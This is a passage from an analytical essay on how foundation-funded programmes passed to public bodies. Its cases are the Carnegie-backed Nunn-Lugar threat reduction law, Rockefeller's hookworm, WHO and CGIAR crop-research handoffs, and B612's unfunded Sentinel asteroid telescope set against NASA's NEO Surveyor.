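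### What the study put into the law

Soskis left open how much of the study made its way into the legislation, but the Congressional Record provides a partial answer. Nunn read out the study's main conclusions, and the amendment's opening findings repeat them almost word for word. Both, for example, list the "seizure, theft, sale, or use of nuclear weapons or components" among the dangers.

The sections that set up the programme are harder to trace to Harvard. They let the United States help destroy weapons, transport, store and safeguard them in the meantime, and stop them from spreading. Carter and his colleagues had recommended much the same, but so had Nunn and Aspin. President Bush had also suggested on 27 September that the two countries explore cooperation on storing, transporting and destroying warheads.

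Senators negotiated the conditions for aid. Before a republic could receive help, the US president had to certify that it was committed to six things, including paying a substantial share of the cost itself, not replacing the weapons it destroyed, and respecting human rights. Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, had asked for a condition on verification. Joe Biden, then a senator, thought the list was illogical because the United States would be safer without the weapons whatever else the recipient did.

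Others had identified the danger before the study did. On 6 September Graham Allison, also of Harvard, sent a private memorandum about loose Soviet weapons to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Aspin published a paper on the subject on 12 September. On 13 September the conservative Heritage Foundation published *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, in which Spring (1991) accepted that the concern was legitimate but complained that Western leaders were using it as a reason to prop up the central government in Moscow.

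The Senate also influenced the researchers. Sara Kutchesfahani interviewed many of those involved for a 2010 doctoral dissertation, which Soskis excerpts at length. A senior official who had been on the Harvard centre's staff told her that Nunn's interest had sped up the project and sharpened its focus, and that Carter had not gone to the meeting to sell a particular programme. But the same official thought that without the study, Congress "may not have had the content" for its response. Most likely, the study gave Nunn's existing plan detail and authority, which it badly needed after the defeat of 13 November.

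Carter's team might have written the study with university money even if the foundations had not funded it. Soskis listed this as a question he had not resolved.

### Hamburg's introductions

Kutchesfahani treats the researchers, the Soviet specialists and the legislators as an epistemic community, a term in international relations for a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and how to address it. In her account, the network first presented loose weapons as a threat to American and international security, then spread the idea through regular meetings, and finally got it into law through Nunn and Lugar. Hamburg was most important in the last stage, when he connected the experts with the senators. One of her interviewees called him the "principal instigator" of the meeting on 19 November.

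That meeting worked partly because the participants already knew one another. Carter and Perry recalled that they had often met both senators at events Carnegie sponsored. Of all the claims made for the foundations, the claim that they helped build these relationships has the best support. Several people wrote papers on Soviet weapons that autumn, but it is hard to think of anyone besides Carnegie who would have spent eight years introducing arms-control scholars to senators, and those relationships could not have been built in six days.

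Kutchesfahani gives at least as much credit to the Soviet visitors, who she thinks did more than anyone to convey a sense of crisis. In October Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister of atomic energy, asked Congress for $400 million, the same sum as in the final law. One American expert told her, "None of this would have happened without Russian involvement."

This is evidence against the view that foundations produced the law, though the Soviet visits were not entirely separate from the grants. The Federation of American Scientists and the NRDC had invited Mikhailov's delegation, and all three foundations had supported the NRDC's verification work. Jane Wales, who ran Carnegie's programme under Hamburg, later listed Rogov and Kokoshin's Moscow institute as part of the consortium Carnegie supported. Soskis doubts that the visitors turned the subject from aid into national security, since the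 American researchers had already been treating it as a national security matter.

If the grants mainly brought the law forward, as Soskis concluded, they did so by perhaps three or four months, since Congress was about to adjourn and Nunn spoke of February or March as the next opportunity. A delay of that length might not have set the work back much, because the United States and Russia did not sign the agreement that established the programme until June 1992. The delay would have mattered more in diplomacy. In mid-December American and Soviet scientists met in Moscow and Kyiv to discuss how to use the $400 million. In the same week Secretary of State James Baker visited the four republics that held strategic nuclear weapons and told them that the United States did not want new nuclear states. Without the law, the Americans would have had much less to offer.

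### From grantees to officials

In March 1992 Carnegie helped pay for a trip to Russia and Ukraine by Nunn, Lugar, two other senators, Carter, Perry and Hamburg. When they returned, Nunn and Lugar got Congress to let the programme pay for converting defence industry, environmental clean-up and housing for officers who had lost their posts. All three uses had been in the Nunn-Aspin plan.

Bill Clinton became president in January 1993 and chose Aspin as his first secretary of defence and Perry as his second. Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for carrying out Nunn-Lugar. The Department of War's *Carter*, a 2016 news report on the programme's 25th anniversary, names two more people who also moved into government to work on it. Laura Holgate, Carter's assistant at Harvard, became the deputy assistant secretary for the programme. Wales, who at Carnegie had funded Carter's work,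 helped coordinate it from the staff of the National Security Council.

It is probably rare for so many recipients of a research grant to end up running the resulting programme, but this doesn't show that the grants got them their jobs. Perry had been a senior Pentagon official in the 1970s and would have been a candidate anyway. The grants more plausibly helped Carter and Holgate, who had spent the months before the law passed working on the problem they were later hired to deal with. But if Bush had won the 1992 election, other people would probably have run the programme.

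### Results, and an argument about money

Most figures for what Nunn-Lugar achieved come from people who created or ran it. By Lugar's count, which Soskis reproduces, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers and 32 nuclear submarines by December 2009. Gloria Duffy, who negotiated the early agreements for the Pentagon, gave larger totals in a 2016 column for the Commonwealth Club, a public forum in California. She wrote that the programme had eliminated 2,650 missiles and bombers, and had eliminated or helped to eliminate more than 11,000 warheads, at a cost of more than $15 billion.

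*The Origins of Nunn-Lugar and Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Bernstein and Wood, 2010) describes a base at Pervomaysk in Ukraine whose missiles carried hundreds of warheads aimed at the United States. The programme destroyed the missiles and their silos. In 1994, Project Sapphire removed 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 weapons. Within four years of the law, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to become non-nuclear states.

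The ratio of Duffy's $15 billion to MacArthur's $5 million grant, 3,000 to 1, is nearly meaningless as a measure of public spending per private dollar. The grant also paid for other research, other foundations contributed, and Soskis had not been able to establish what Carnegie and MacArthur spent in total.

Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, raised the main objection to the programme in the Senate before it existed. He argued that money is fungible, so if Americans paid to destroy old Soviet missiles, Moscow could spend whatever it saved on new ones. This is a form of crowding out, because the Soviet government, like a donor whose cause gains state funding, could move its own money elsewhere once someone else was paying.

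Lugar accepted that the Soviets might eventually have paid for the destruction themselves, but said it was worth spending American money to have it happen sooner. He added that the president could hire American contractors. That would keep the cash out of Soviet hands, but Moscow would still save any money it would otherwise have spent on the work. According to Biden, an aide to Gorbachev had told American officials that the Soviet military would need 40 years to dismantle its arsenal with existing facilities. On that schedule, Moscow would have spent little each year, so American funding would have replaced little yearly Soviet spending.

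The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, returned to the argument after Russia went to war in Chechnya in 1994. It said the programme had become a Pentagon bureaucracy, had done "relatively little" to destroy weapons, and had spent money on side projects such as housing for former officers. It also said American help had freed Russian money for the war and for new weapons, and urged Congress to end the funding.

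Cato was writing when the programme was only a few years old, and the later totals are good evidence against the charge that it achieved little. They are weaker evidence against Wallop's objection, because the START treaty, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, already required deep cuts, so the Russians would have destroyed some of these weapons anyway. Project Sapphire and the missiles in Ukraine are better evidence against it, because the worry there was that a new and poor country would keep what it had inherited or lose control of it.

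### After Russia left

Government funding continued long after the emergency. President Clinton's officials designed most of the projects, and George W. Bush doubled the funding after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Budjeryn and colleagues. Congress also dropped the yearly certification requirement during Bush's presidency. In November 2014, Russia, which had seized Crimea earlier that year, told the United States that it would approve no new nuclear security projects for 2015. This effectively ended the work in the country Congress had mainly intended it for.

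By then the programme had taken on other work. In 2016 Carter, then secretary of defence, described it as a global effort that also dealt with terrorism and with chemical and biological weapons. It still exists, and Cooperative Threat Reduction has its own category in the Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*, part of the budget request for the year that began in October 2026.

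The Energy Department does related work through a separate and much broader account, Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts that account at $2.37 billion for fiscal 2026, with a request for 1% more in 2027. So the government has kept funding the approach that Carnegie's grantees proposed, but now applies it mostly to other countries and partly to other weapons.

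### What stayed private

Private groups went on working alongside the public programme, and some of their founders came from government. Kenneth Luongo, who had worked on Russian nuclear security at the Energy Department, founded the Russian-American Nuclear Security Advisory Council (RANSAC) in 1997 to keep up pressure on officials from outside. RANSAC claims credit for the idea of the Nuclear Cities Initiative, under which the Energy Department tried to shrink Russia's weapons complex and find civilian work for scientists in its closed cities.

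Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Opening the Closed Cities of the Soviet Union* (2010) is a funder's unusually frank account of what followed. This time Carnegie began funding after the government did. Its first grant, $25,000 in 1999, helped fund a conference on how private groups could support the initiative, and its grants to RANSAC eventually came to about $768,000. Congressional auditors reported in 2001 that most of the initiative's money was being spent on administration in the United States. Few businesses appeared in the closed cities, Russia's security services made visits harder, and rising oil prices made Moscow less interested in American money. The initiative effectively ended in 2003, after the two governments failed to agree on who would be liable for American work in Russia.

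Some of the private work outlasted the programme. Yuri Yudin, a Russian nuclear scientist, ran a small nonproliferation centre in the closed city of Sarov and credited its survival to the Russian American Nuclear Security Advisory Council (RANSAC), which helped it reach foundations.

Nunn left the Senate in 1997 and four years later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which worked on many of the same dangers. Carnegie made its first grant to the organization in 2004. MacArthur also kept funding nuclear security work for three decades after the law passed, and a later section covers its decision to stop.

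## Field programmes passed to public bodies: Rockefeller, the WHO and CGIAR

Unlike Carnegie's grantees, the charities of oil magnate John D. Rockefeller worked on problems whose solutions could be tested in trials, such as intestinal worms and poor harvests. They would run a programme, have a government pay a larger share of it each year, and then leave.

Hookworm and chronic hunger are common, so the results of work on them could be seen quickly, which made that work easier to hand over. A doctor could look for worm eggs in a patient's stool before and after treatment, and a farmer could see a better harvest within a season. These cases are therefore weak evidence of whether governments will take over work on rare catastrophes, but they show what can happen to a programme in the decades after its founder withdraws.

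### Hookworm in the American South

Hookworm larvae live in soil contaminated with human waste and usually enter the body through bare feet. The adult worms feed on blood in the gut and cause anaemia, which leaves people exhausted. In 1909 Rockefeller promised $1 million for a five-year campaign in the southern states. Its doctors worked through state boards of health, treated people with a cheap drug at travelling clinics, and urged families to build privies so the eggs would no longer reach the soil.

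Many Southerners resented the hookworm campaign. Businessmen and politicians were promoting the region as prosperous, and newspapers called Rockefeller a carpetbagger. Some people claimed that the advice to wear shoes was a trick to sell footwear, according to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*.

Rockefeller's campaign closed in 1914 without eradicating hookworm, but it left the South with a better public health system, so the handoff to public bodies did not depend on reaching the original goal. The campaign also built on reforms that Southerners had already begun, and some of the improvement would probably have come without Rockefeller.

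### Contracts with a falling share

The Rockefeller Foundation, created in 1913, took the method abroad through what became its International Health Division. *The Outlawry of Disease* (1923), a British journal's account of this work, quotes the division's view that private money was best spent on "awakening public opinion" and encouraging officials to set up permanent agencies.

Under the division's agreements, the foundation's share of the cost commonly started high and fell in steps. A hypothetical county health office that costs $10,000 a year illustrates the arithmetic.

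| Year | Foundation pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,000 (80%) | $2,000 (20%) |
| 2 | $6,000 (60%) | $4,000 (40%) |
| 3 | $4,000 (40%) | $6,000 (60%) |
| 4 | $2,000 (20%) | $8,000 (80%) |
| 5 | Nothing | $10,000 (100%) |

The foundation spends $20,000 in all under the staged contract, and the county's bill never rises by more than $2,000 a year. By the time the foundation leaves, the county has had the office in its budget for four years. If the foundation had instead spent the same sum by paying the whole cost for two years, the county's bill would then have jumped from nothing to $10,000 in a single year. The foundation also learns before it has spent much if officials won't pay $2,000 in the first year.

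Handing over a pilot's costs in stages works less well when the government's eventual programme has to be far bigger than the pilot, as with the Heinz Endowment's preschool project in Pennsylvania. Taking on the pilot's costs gradually could not have prepared the state for the cost of the full programme. A staged contract also favours places that can afford to take over, and a very poor county might need a health office most but be least able to sign.

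### The League of Nations and the WHO

The division also trained the people who would run the public agencies. Its Mexican fellowships produced 67 master's graduates and one doctor of public health between the 1920s and the 1950s, mostly at Johns Hopkins University, according to *Leadership, institution building and pay-back of health systems research in Mexico*. Mexico's plan for a federal health service closely followed the practice of American cities.

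By the early 1920s few governments matched the scale of the foundation's work abroad. It spent more than £15 million on all its activities in its first decade, according to *Internationalising Health* (1923), another British report. Of the health programme's targets, yellow fever was the closest to a catastrophic risk, because it caused sudden and deadly epidemics in port cities. By 1922 reported cases came only from Mexico, northern Brazil, parts of the West African coast, and ships from those places. In the 1930s the foundation's laboratories developed the yellow fever vaccine that doctors still use.

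The foundation was also an important donor to the League of Nations Health Organization, which governments set up in Geneva after the First World War. The organization's work included collecting reports of epidemics and arranging for health officials to visit other countries. *Health and the Chronology of Global Governance* describes Rockefeller's contribution as "the crucial funding". This reversed the usual order of a handoff, since a private donor kept an existing public body going. The United States never joined the League, so for years an American foundation paid for international work that the American government would not support as a member.

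The WHO took over the League's health work in 1948. Its member states owed annual dues, so it did not need a foundation to pay its basic costs. The Rockefeller Foundation closed its health division in 1951.

Staff and methods also passed from the Rockefeller division to the WHO. Fred Soper, who had spent most of his career with the division, led a campaign that cleared Brazil of a malaria-spreading African mosquito by 1940. In 1947 he became director of the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, which became the WHO's regional office for the Americas in 1949. Marcolino Candau, a Brazilian doctor who had worked under Soper, led the WHO from 1953 to 1973. In 1955 the WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide, mainly by spraying houses with insecticide. It gave up that goal in 1969, although malaria had disappeared from many countries by then.

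Rockefeller money probably shaped the WHO more than it helped create it. Governments had held international conferences on epidemics since 1851 and had opened a permanent health office in Paris in 1907. After the Second World War, they were creating agencies for most kinds of international work. They would very likely have founded a health agency anyway, but without Rockefeller's health division it would have had fewer experienced staff, and they might have had less faith in eradication.

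### Wheat in Mexico and rice in the Philippines

The farming programme grew partly out of the hookworm campaign. John Ferrell, who had worked on the campaign in North Carolina, wanted the foundation to teach better farming in Mexico. He modelled his proposal on the work of Seaman Knapp, who had persuaded Southern farmers to try new methods on their own land. HistPhil's *The Green Revolution* (2016) describes how Ferrell recruited the American ambassador, Josephus Daniels, who had written about both the hookworm campaign and Knapp's work as a young journalist in Raleigh. The foundation's president responded somewhat positively in 1940, and the programme began in 1943.

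Selçuk Özgediz, who worked in the crop-research network for 27 years, wrote its official history, *The CGIAR at 40* (2012). According to that history, progress was slow at first. In 1955 Norman Borlaug and his colleagues used genes from Japan to breed a short wheat whose stiff stems could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. Farmers received the new varieties from 1961, and Mexican wheat yields doubled in seven years.

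The foundation next wanted to set up an international rice institute. It planned to pay for the buildings and asked the governments of Asia's main rice-growing countries to commit to paying the running costs before the institute existed, but they were not interested.

The Ford Foundation filled the gap. It had four times Rockefeller's endowment but less experience with crops, so it agreed to pay for construction while Rockefeller supplied the scientists and covered the running costs. The deal is said to have begun on a commuter train to New York that George Harrar of Rockefeller and Forrest "Frosty" Hill of Ford both took. Ford contributed $7.15 million in 1959, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Seed Money*. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) was legally established in the Philippines in 1960 and released its first famous variety, IR8, in 1966.

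Mexico's president visited IRRI in 1962 and wanted a similar institute in Mexico. This led to CIMMYT, the international centre for maize and wheat, which took its final form in 1966. In 1967 the two foundations set up centres for tropical farming in Nigeria (IITA) and Colombia (CIAT). They went ahead in Nigeria despite two coups the year before, and Ford spent over $14 million on construction there, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Birth of International Agricultural Research Institutes in the Mid 20th Century*.

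Robert Herdt, an economist who later worked for Rockefeller, recalls in *People, institutions, and technology* (2012) that both foundations wanted "to work themselves out of a job" and hand over to local people. Supporting four centres had instead made the job bigger. In 1971 each foundation gave about $3 million a year towards the centres' core budgets, which totalled $10 million and were due to reach $16 million by 1975.

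### The Bellagio meetings

In April 1969 Harrar, by then Rockefeller's president, invited the heads of the main aid agencies to the foundation's villa at Bellagio. Lowell Hardin, an economist with the Ford Foundation, was one of eight advisers among the 24 people there. In *From the Archives*, Hardin recalls telling the officials that rice research had earned returns of more than 50%. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, said that if the centres could produce returns like that, "I will help you raise the money you need". John Hannah, the head of USAID, the American aid agency, suggested that the United States might give a dollar for every three from other donors.

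Hannah's offer worked against crowding out, because each new donor made the American contribution larger instead of replacing it. Under such a rule, a government that gave $3 million could expect the centres to receive $4 million. Dana Dalrymple, an American official who worked on the programme from 1972, later wrote that the rule had been very useful in the early years of rapid growth.

A year later, at another Bellagio meeting, McNamara estimated that the centres would need about $44 million a year by 1975, including $10 million a year to build new ones. The record of that meeting, *Conference of Heads of Assistance Agencies, Bellagio, Italy, April 8-9, 1970* (1970), also shows that several participants wanted the foundations to keep the lead in planning and to arrange for good management, even though governments were offering to pay for the centres.

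Özgediz's figures show that the Bank gave $54.9 million in the whole of the 1970s, so the $50 million a year that the Rockefeller Foundation credits McNamara with committing can't have been the Bank's own money. McNamara's main contribution was to bring in other donors.

The officials still had to settle whether the World Bank or the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) should lead, and whether donors should pool their money. On 19 May 1971 they founded the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, or CGIAR. The Bank, the FAO and the UN Development Programme sponsored it, and the Bank supplied the chairman. Seventeen of the 28 delegations at the meeting joined. Each donor chose which centres to fund, and each centre kept its own board. A committee of scientists, including Harrar, advised on what to study.

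CGIAR fits voluntary failure theory closely, because the cost had outgrown private money and governments paid while independent institutes continued the work. It also supports the discovery argument, because donors came in after the wheat and rice varieties had succeeded, although CIAT and IITA had hardly started. But rich countries and international banks took over funding the research, which was meant to help Asian, African and Latin American farmers, and the governments that paid were mostly not the ones that had turned Harrar down in the 1950s.

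### The foundations' shrinking share

CGIAR's funding grew from $21 million in 1972 to $141 million in 1980. Prices roughly doubled over those years, so the real increase was a little more than threefold. The number of centres rose from four to thirteen.

| Period | Total funding | From Rockefeller and Ford | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $10 million (core budgets of the four centres) | About $6 million | About 60% |
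| 1971–80 | At least $435 million | $44.4 million | At most 10% |
| 1997 | $320.4 million | About $5.3 million | Under 2% |

The $435 million counts only the ten largest donors' contributions, so the true total was higher and the foundations' share was lower. The United States gave $134.7 million in that decade, three times as much as the two foundations together. Neither foundation was among the ten largest donors in any later decade. The 1997 figures come from CGIAR's financial report for that year.

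The size of the foundations' early support is uncertain. Hardin says the two foundations provided only $2.3 million for the four centres in 1969, so either they more than doubled their support in two years or the accounts cover different things. On either figure, their support later fell in real terms as well as a share of the total. The $6 million they gave in 1971 was worth about $24 million in 1997 prices, so their combined support had fallen by more than three-quarters in real terms. Judged by whether the work would survive the founders' departure, the centres had clearly passed into public hands.

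CGIAR remained short of money under public funding. In its 1979 report, it warned that the centres' requests for 1980 exceeded expected contributions by $9–10 million, and its staff proposed delaying new projects, equipment and housing. The report also proposed real growth of 10% a year until 1984, but the budget stayed fairly flat in real terms from 1980 to 2000 while the centres took on many more subjects, according to Beintema and Echeverría's *Evolution of CGIAR Funding*. In 1998, when only three of CGIAR's about 50 donors were foundations, Anderson and Dalrymple still called it "a rather fragile institution, especially in its funding" in *The World Bank, the Grant Program, and the CGIAR*.

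### A new foundation and an old donor

CGIAR's spending more than doubled in real terms between 2006 and 2014, when it passed $1 billion, and then fell by about a quarter by 2018. Beintema and Echeverría found that money for the system's shared research programmes had more than halved between 2014 and 2019, and that projects of less than three years had become common. Breeding a new crop variety often takes longer than that. Governments had taken over the foundations' institutes and then begun to fund them with short grants, a practice for which foundations are often criticized.

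The World Bank also wanted to pay less. It had given CGIAR $45 million in 1997. In 2015 it kept $30 million for the network in its budget but said it was looking for other ways to fund it. The Hagstrom Report's *World Bank continues CGIAR funding only after U.S. push to maintain it* attributes even that sum to American pressure.

Private funding returned with the Gates Foundation, which began giving in 2004 and supplied 10% of CGIAR's funding in the 2010s, twice the World Bank's share. Contributions from the Bank, Canada and Japan fell after the foundation began giving. Its grants may have crowded out theirs, but Japan's share had already peaked in the 1990s and the Bank had its own reasons for giving less.

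The United States made the most generous offer at Bellagio and was CGIAR's largest donor in the 2010s, giving 17% of the total. It paid mainly through USAID, which the Trump administration closed in July 2025, moving the surviving aid programmes to the State Department. The United States is now the least certain of the big donors, because its support in 2026 depends on yearly appropriations and on a department with many other uses for the money.

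### Worms before doctors

Critics object that the health programme chose diseases a campaign could attack instead of building general medical care. Hookworm, for example, killed far fewer people in the South than several other diseases. *How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South Reflected and Reinforced Systemic Racial Health Inequality* suggests that philanthropists saw hookworm as a way to win national sympathy quickly and draw attention to filthy conditions in the countryside. Many deadlier diseases spread in the same conditions, so a privy built to prevent hookworm also protected a family from some of them.

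That defence works well for the Southern campaign but less well for what followed. While Rockefeller-trained officials were building Mexico's health service, the government did not make medical care a priority, and care for workers developed separately and haphazardly. Staged contracts may have made this worse, because a poor health ministry that has to match a grant for one disease has less to spend on everything else.

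The dispute continued inside the WHO. In 1978 its member states met at Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and called for basic health care for everyone. The next year, at a Rockefeller meeting in Bellagio, two American doctors proposed concentrating on a short list of cheap measures, such as vaccination, until countries could afford more. They argued that the poor would otherwise wait decades for a complete service. This is a serious argument, but countries that start with a short list may never expand it.

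### American interests

The historian Anne-Emanuelle Birn, a sharp critic of both Rockefeller and Gates, describes a "global health plutocracy" in *U.S. Philanthrocapitalism and the Global Health Agenda* (2018) and calls for people to resist it. *From Modern Planetary Health to Decolonial Promotion of One Health of Peripheries* argues that large gifts can make great fortunes look legitimate and help the rich avoid responsibility for poverty.

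American foreign policy helped the farming programme. Ferrell's proposal for Mexico suited Franklin Roosevelt's Good Neighbor Policy towards Latin America, and during the Cold War officials in Washington hoped that better harvests would keep Asian countries from turning communist. Host governments agreed to the work, though small farmers had little say in it. Mexico's president asked for a centre like IRRI, and Nigeria's government found land for one during a political crisis.

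The Cold War also makes it harder to judge how much credit the foundations deserve. The United States might have paid for crop research in Asia anyway, for strategic reasons, in which case the foundations changed the form of the research more than its amount. They gave Washington working institutes with international staff, which were probably easier for other governments to support than an American programme would have been.

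### What the new seeds did

The spread of high-yielding wheat and rice became known as the Green Revolution. By 1974–75 the new rice covered almost 30% of India's rice land and about 65% of the Philippines'. The rice needed a lot of fertilizer and carefully managed water, and critics blamed it for environmental damage and for bringing large agricultural companies into Philippine farming.

Hardin recalls that the people at Bellagio had worried about a growing gap between small farmers and large landowners, and about exhausted soil and water, but decided that the need for food mattered more. The damage they feared did occur in some places.

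*The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020), written for a group that campaigns for agricultural research, gives the largest estimate of the benefits. It puts CGIAR's spending over five decades at about $60 billion in present value and the return at ten times that. Even if the true return were a third as large, the research would have been a very good investment. But the total does not show how the gains were divided between rich and poor farmers, or between farmers and the people who bought cheaper food.

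Whether the seeds averted famine is harder to establish than how much they yielded, because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without them. Two American brothers, William and Paul Paddock, had predicted that India would face famine by 1975, and it did not. The new wheat and rice surely helped, but the prediction may also have been too gloomy. Funders of asteroid or pandemic defence face the same difficulty in estimating what they have prevented.

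### The founders' priorities

A public body that takes over a foundation's programme may also keep the foundation's choices about what to fund. The four centres that Rockefeller and Ford created still accounted for nearly 40% of spending by CGIAR's centres in 2019, almost half a century after the handoff. Cereals also topped CGIAR's first list of priorities, in 1973. Its advisory committee considered fish farming eleven times between 1971 and 1976, but CGIAR did not admit a fish research centre until 1992.

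The donors did broaden the research to include livestock, dry farmland, forests and food policy. By 2015 more than half of the spending went to sub-Saharan Africa, which the early wheat and rice programmes had largely bypassed. IITA had started work there on crops such as cassava and yams before the handoff, and a review after ten years found that its results had come slowly. Most of the changes came from adding centres. Closing or shrinking an old one was harder because each had a board, staff and host government to defend it.

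## B612's private asteroid telescope and NASA's public one

In 2012, the B612 Foundation began asking private donors to cover the full cost of Sentinel, a telescope for finding asteroids that existed only as a design. It raised very little of the money, and NASA is now building a similar telescope. Rockefeller and Ford, by contrast, had working crop research centres to show governments by the time those governments agreed to pay for such research.

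### The survey Congress asked for

In October 2001 the astronaut Ed Lu and the astrophysicist Piet Hut held a workshop in Houston on how to deflect an asteroid. A year later they founded B612 with the Apollo 9 astronaut Rusty Schweickart and the planetary scientist Clark Chapman, and named it after the asteroid in *The Little Prince*. One of their ideas was a "gravity tractor", a spacecraft that would hover beside an asteroid for years and pull it off course with its faint gravity. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Asteroid Watch*, the founders assumed that NASA would find the asteroids.

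Congress had already asked NASA in the 1990s to survey asteroids more than a kilometre across, which could cause a global disaster, and ground-based telescopes eventually found roughly 90% of them. A 2005 law told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come within about 45 million kilometres of Earth's orbit. Lu estimated that one 140 metres across would hit with the force of 100 megatons of TNT.

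The 2005 law was an authorization, so it set a target without supplying any money. In 2007 NASA sent Congress a study of how to reach the target, but said it did not have the funds to expand its survey. According to The Space Review's *A private effort to watch the skies*, NASA estimated that ground-based telescopes would find only 83% of the objects by 2020. A half-metre infrared telescope in a Venus-like orbit could find 89% by itself if it launched by 2013, and together with the ground-based telescopes it could meet the target.

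A telescope in space can work around the clock, whatever the weather on Earth. From near Venus's orbit, it can also look away from the Sun at objects that the Sun's glare hides from observers on the ground. Many asteroids are as dark as coal and reflect little light, but the Sun warms them, and an infrared camera can detect their heat.

In 2010 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, considered a $600 million telescope of this kind that the Colorado company Ball Aerospace had proposed. The council preferred a space telescope for finishing close to the 2020 deadline and a new ground-based telescope, which might take until 2030, for saving money.

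### The wing of an art museum

In a 2011 talk at Google, Lu explained that nobody could deflect an asteroid without finding it first, and that finding it would take a dedicated space telescope. Someone in the audience asked why he didn't just build one, and Lu said it would cost a few hundred million dollars. The questioner had recently donated to a San Francisco art museum that was raising about $400 million for a new wing, and said nobody there thought the sum was impossible.

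In June 2012, B612 announced Sentinel, a space telescope with the same goal as the 2005 law. It would have a half-metre mirror and an infrared camera. After launching on a SpaceX rocket and swinging past Venus, it would scan half the sky every 26 days for at least five and a half years.

Sentinel drew on an existing design. The columnist Leonard David reported in *World's 1st Private Deep-Space Telescope to Hunt Dangerous Asteroids* that Ball, which was to build Sentinel, had worked on such a mission since 2005. Sentinel's mission director, Harold Reitsema, was a retired Ball executive who had presented the company's $600 million proposal to the National Research Council in 2009. B612 paid for some early work on the detectors, but its main contribution was a new way to fund the telescope.

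B612 also hoped to build the telescope for less. Scott Hubbard, a former director of a NASA research centre who worked on the project, expected a private contract to save up to 30%, because Ball would not have to follow the government's accounting rules. A 30% saving on $600 million would bring the cost down to $420 million, which is within the range of B612's published estimates, about $400 million to $450 million. Lu thought NASA would have to pay several times as much.

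### What NASA promised

NASA agreed to help under a Space Act Agreement, a type of contract that lets it work with outside organizations. Physics Today's *NASA ends support of asteroid-hunting Sentinel project* (2015) reported that NASA had agreed to provide "nearly $30 million toward the satellite's development", which sounds like a grant. But SpaceNews reported that the agreement involved no exchange of funds, and B612 called it non-reimbursable.

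Physics Today was summarizing a *Nature* article, which Scientific American reprinted. The *Nature* article said that NASA would provide assistance "worth roughly $30 million" if B612 met its milestones. The assistance was expert advice, help with analysing the data, and time on the Deep Space Network, the large radio antennas that NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. Under NASA's standard clause for non-reimbursable agreements, no money changes hands and each side pays its own costs. The $30 million was therefore an estimate of the value of NASA's services, most of which would have come after launch. NASA estimated that it actually spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time.

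The agreement was to last ten years from June 2012. In return for NASA's help, B612 would send Sentinel's observations to the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid sightings from around the world. B612 was to start its contract with Ball by November 2012, pass design reviews in October 2013 and October 2014, and launch Sentinel in December 2016, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft*.

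### Why the money did not come

B612 needed $30–40 million a year. It took in about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013, and spent over $1.5 million in 2013 on costs such as salaries and consultants. At the end of that year it had less than $1 million in assets. At the 2013 rate it would have needed about 280 years to raise $450 million, even with no other expenses.

The comparison with a museum left out some of what attracts donors to museums. A museum can name a gallery after a donor, and the donor's friends can visit it. A museum appeal that raises half its target may still pay for a smaller building, but Sentinel could not find any asteroids unless it was fully funded, so each donor had to trust that others would give the rest.

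In July 2014 Lindley Johnson, who ran NASA's asteroid programme, told an advisory group that B612 had met none of its milestones. NASA gave formal notice on 13 August 2015 that it was ending the agreement. It had been holding money in reserve to support Sentinel and said it could no longer afford to do so. B612 insisted it would carry on and could return to NASA closer to launch, but by 2017 it had given up the project.

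### From NEOCam to NEO Surveyor

Meanwhile, scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), led by the astronomer Amy Mainzer, had been trying to get approval for their own infrared telescope, the Near-Earth Object Camera (NEOCam). It would sit between Earth and the Sun, much closer to Earth than Sentinel. They proposed it in 2006 and again in 2010 to Discovery, NASA's programme of relatively cheap planetary missions. NASA turned it down both times, but after the second proposal it paid for work on the telescope's detectors.

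On 30 September 2015, seven weeks after NASA's notice to B612, NEOCam became one of five finalists in a third competition. In January 2017 NASA chose two other missions, Lucy and Psyche, which will study asteroids to learn about the early solar system, but it gave NEOCam money for further study.

NASA selects Discovery missions for their scientific merit, which put a survey for public safety at a disadvantage. In June 2019, a National Academies committee recommended in *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* that NASA pay for a dedicated infrared space telescope and stop making planetary defence missions compete with science missions. That September, NASA said it would build the telescope as a directed mission, one ordered without a competition. It based the mission, later named NEO Surveyor, on NEOCam.

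For 2023, NASA requested much less money for the telescope than it had planned to spend, and the expected launch slipped from 2026 to 2028. Congress added $50 million, but a NASA official said this was not enough to restore the earlier date, according to *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor*, a German collection of news reports. NASA formally committed to a cost and a launch date in December 2022. Gizmodo's *NASA’s Next Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Will Launch Later and Cost More Than Expected* reported that the new cost was double the earlier high estimate.

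| Date | Telescope | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Ball's proposal | $600 million |
| 2012–15 | Sentinel | $400–450 million |
| 2015 | NEOCam, as a Discovery mission | At most $450 million, without launch and operations |
| 2019 | NASA's directed mission | $500–600 million |
| 2022 | NEO Surveyor | $1.2 billion to develop; $1.6 billion over its whole life |

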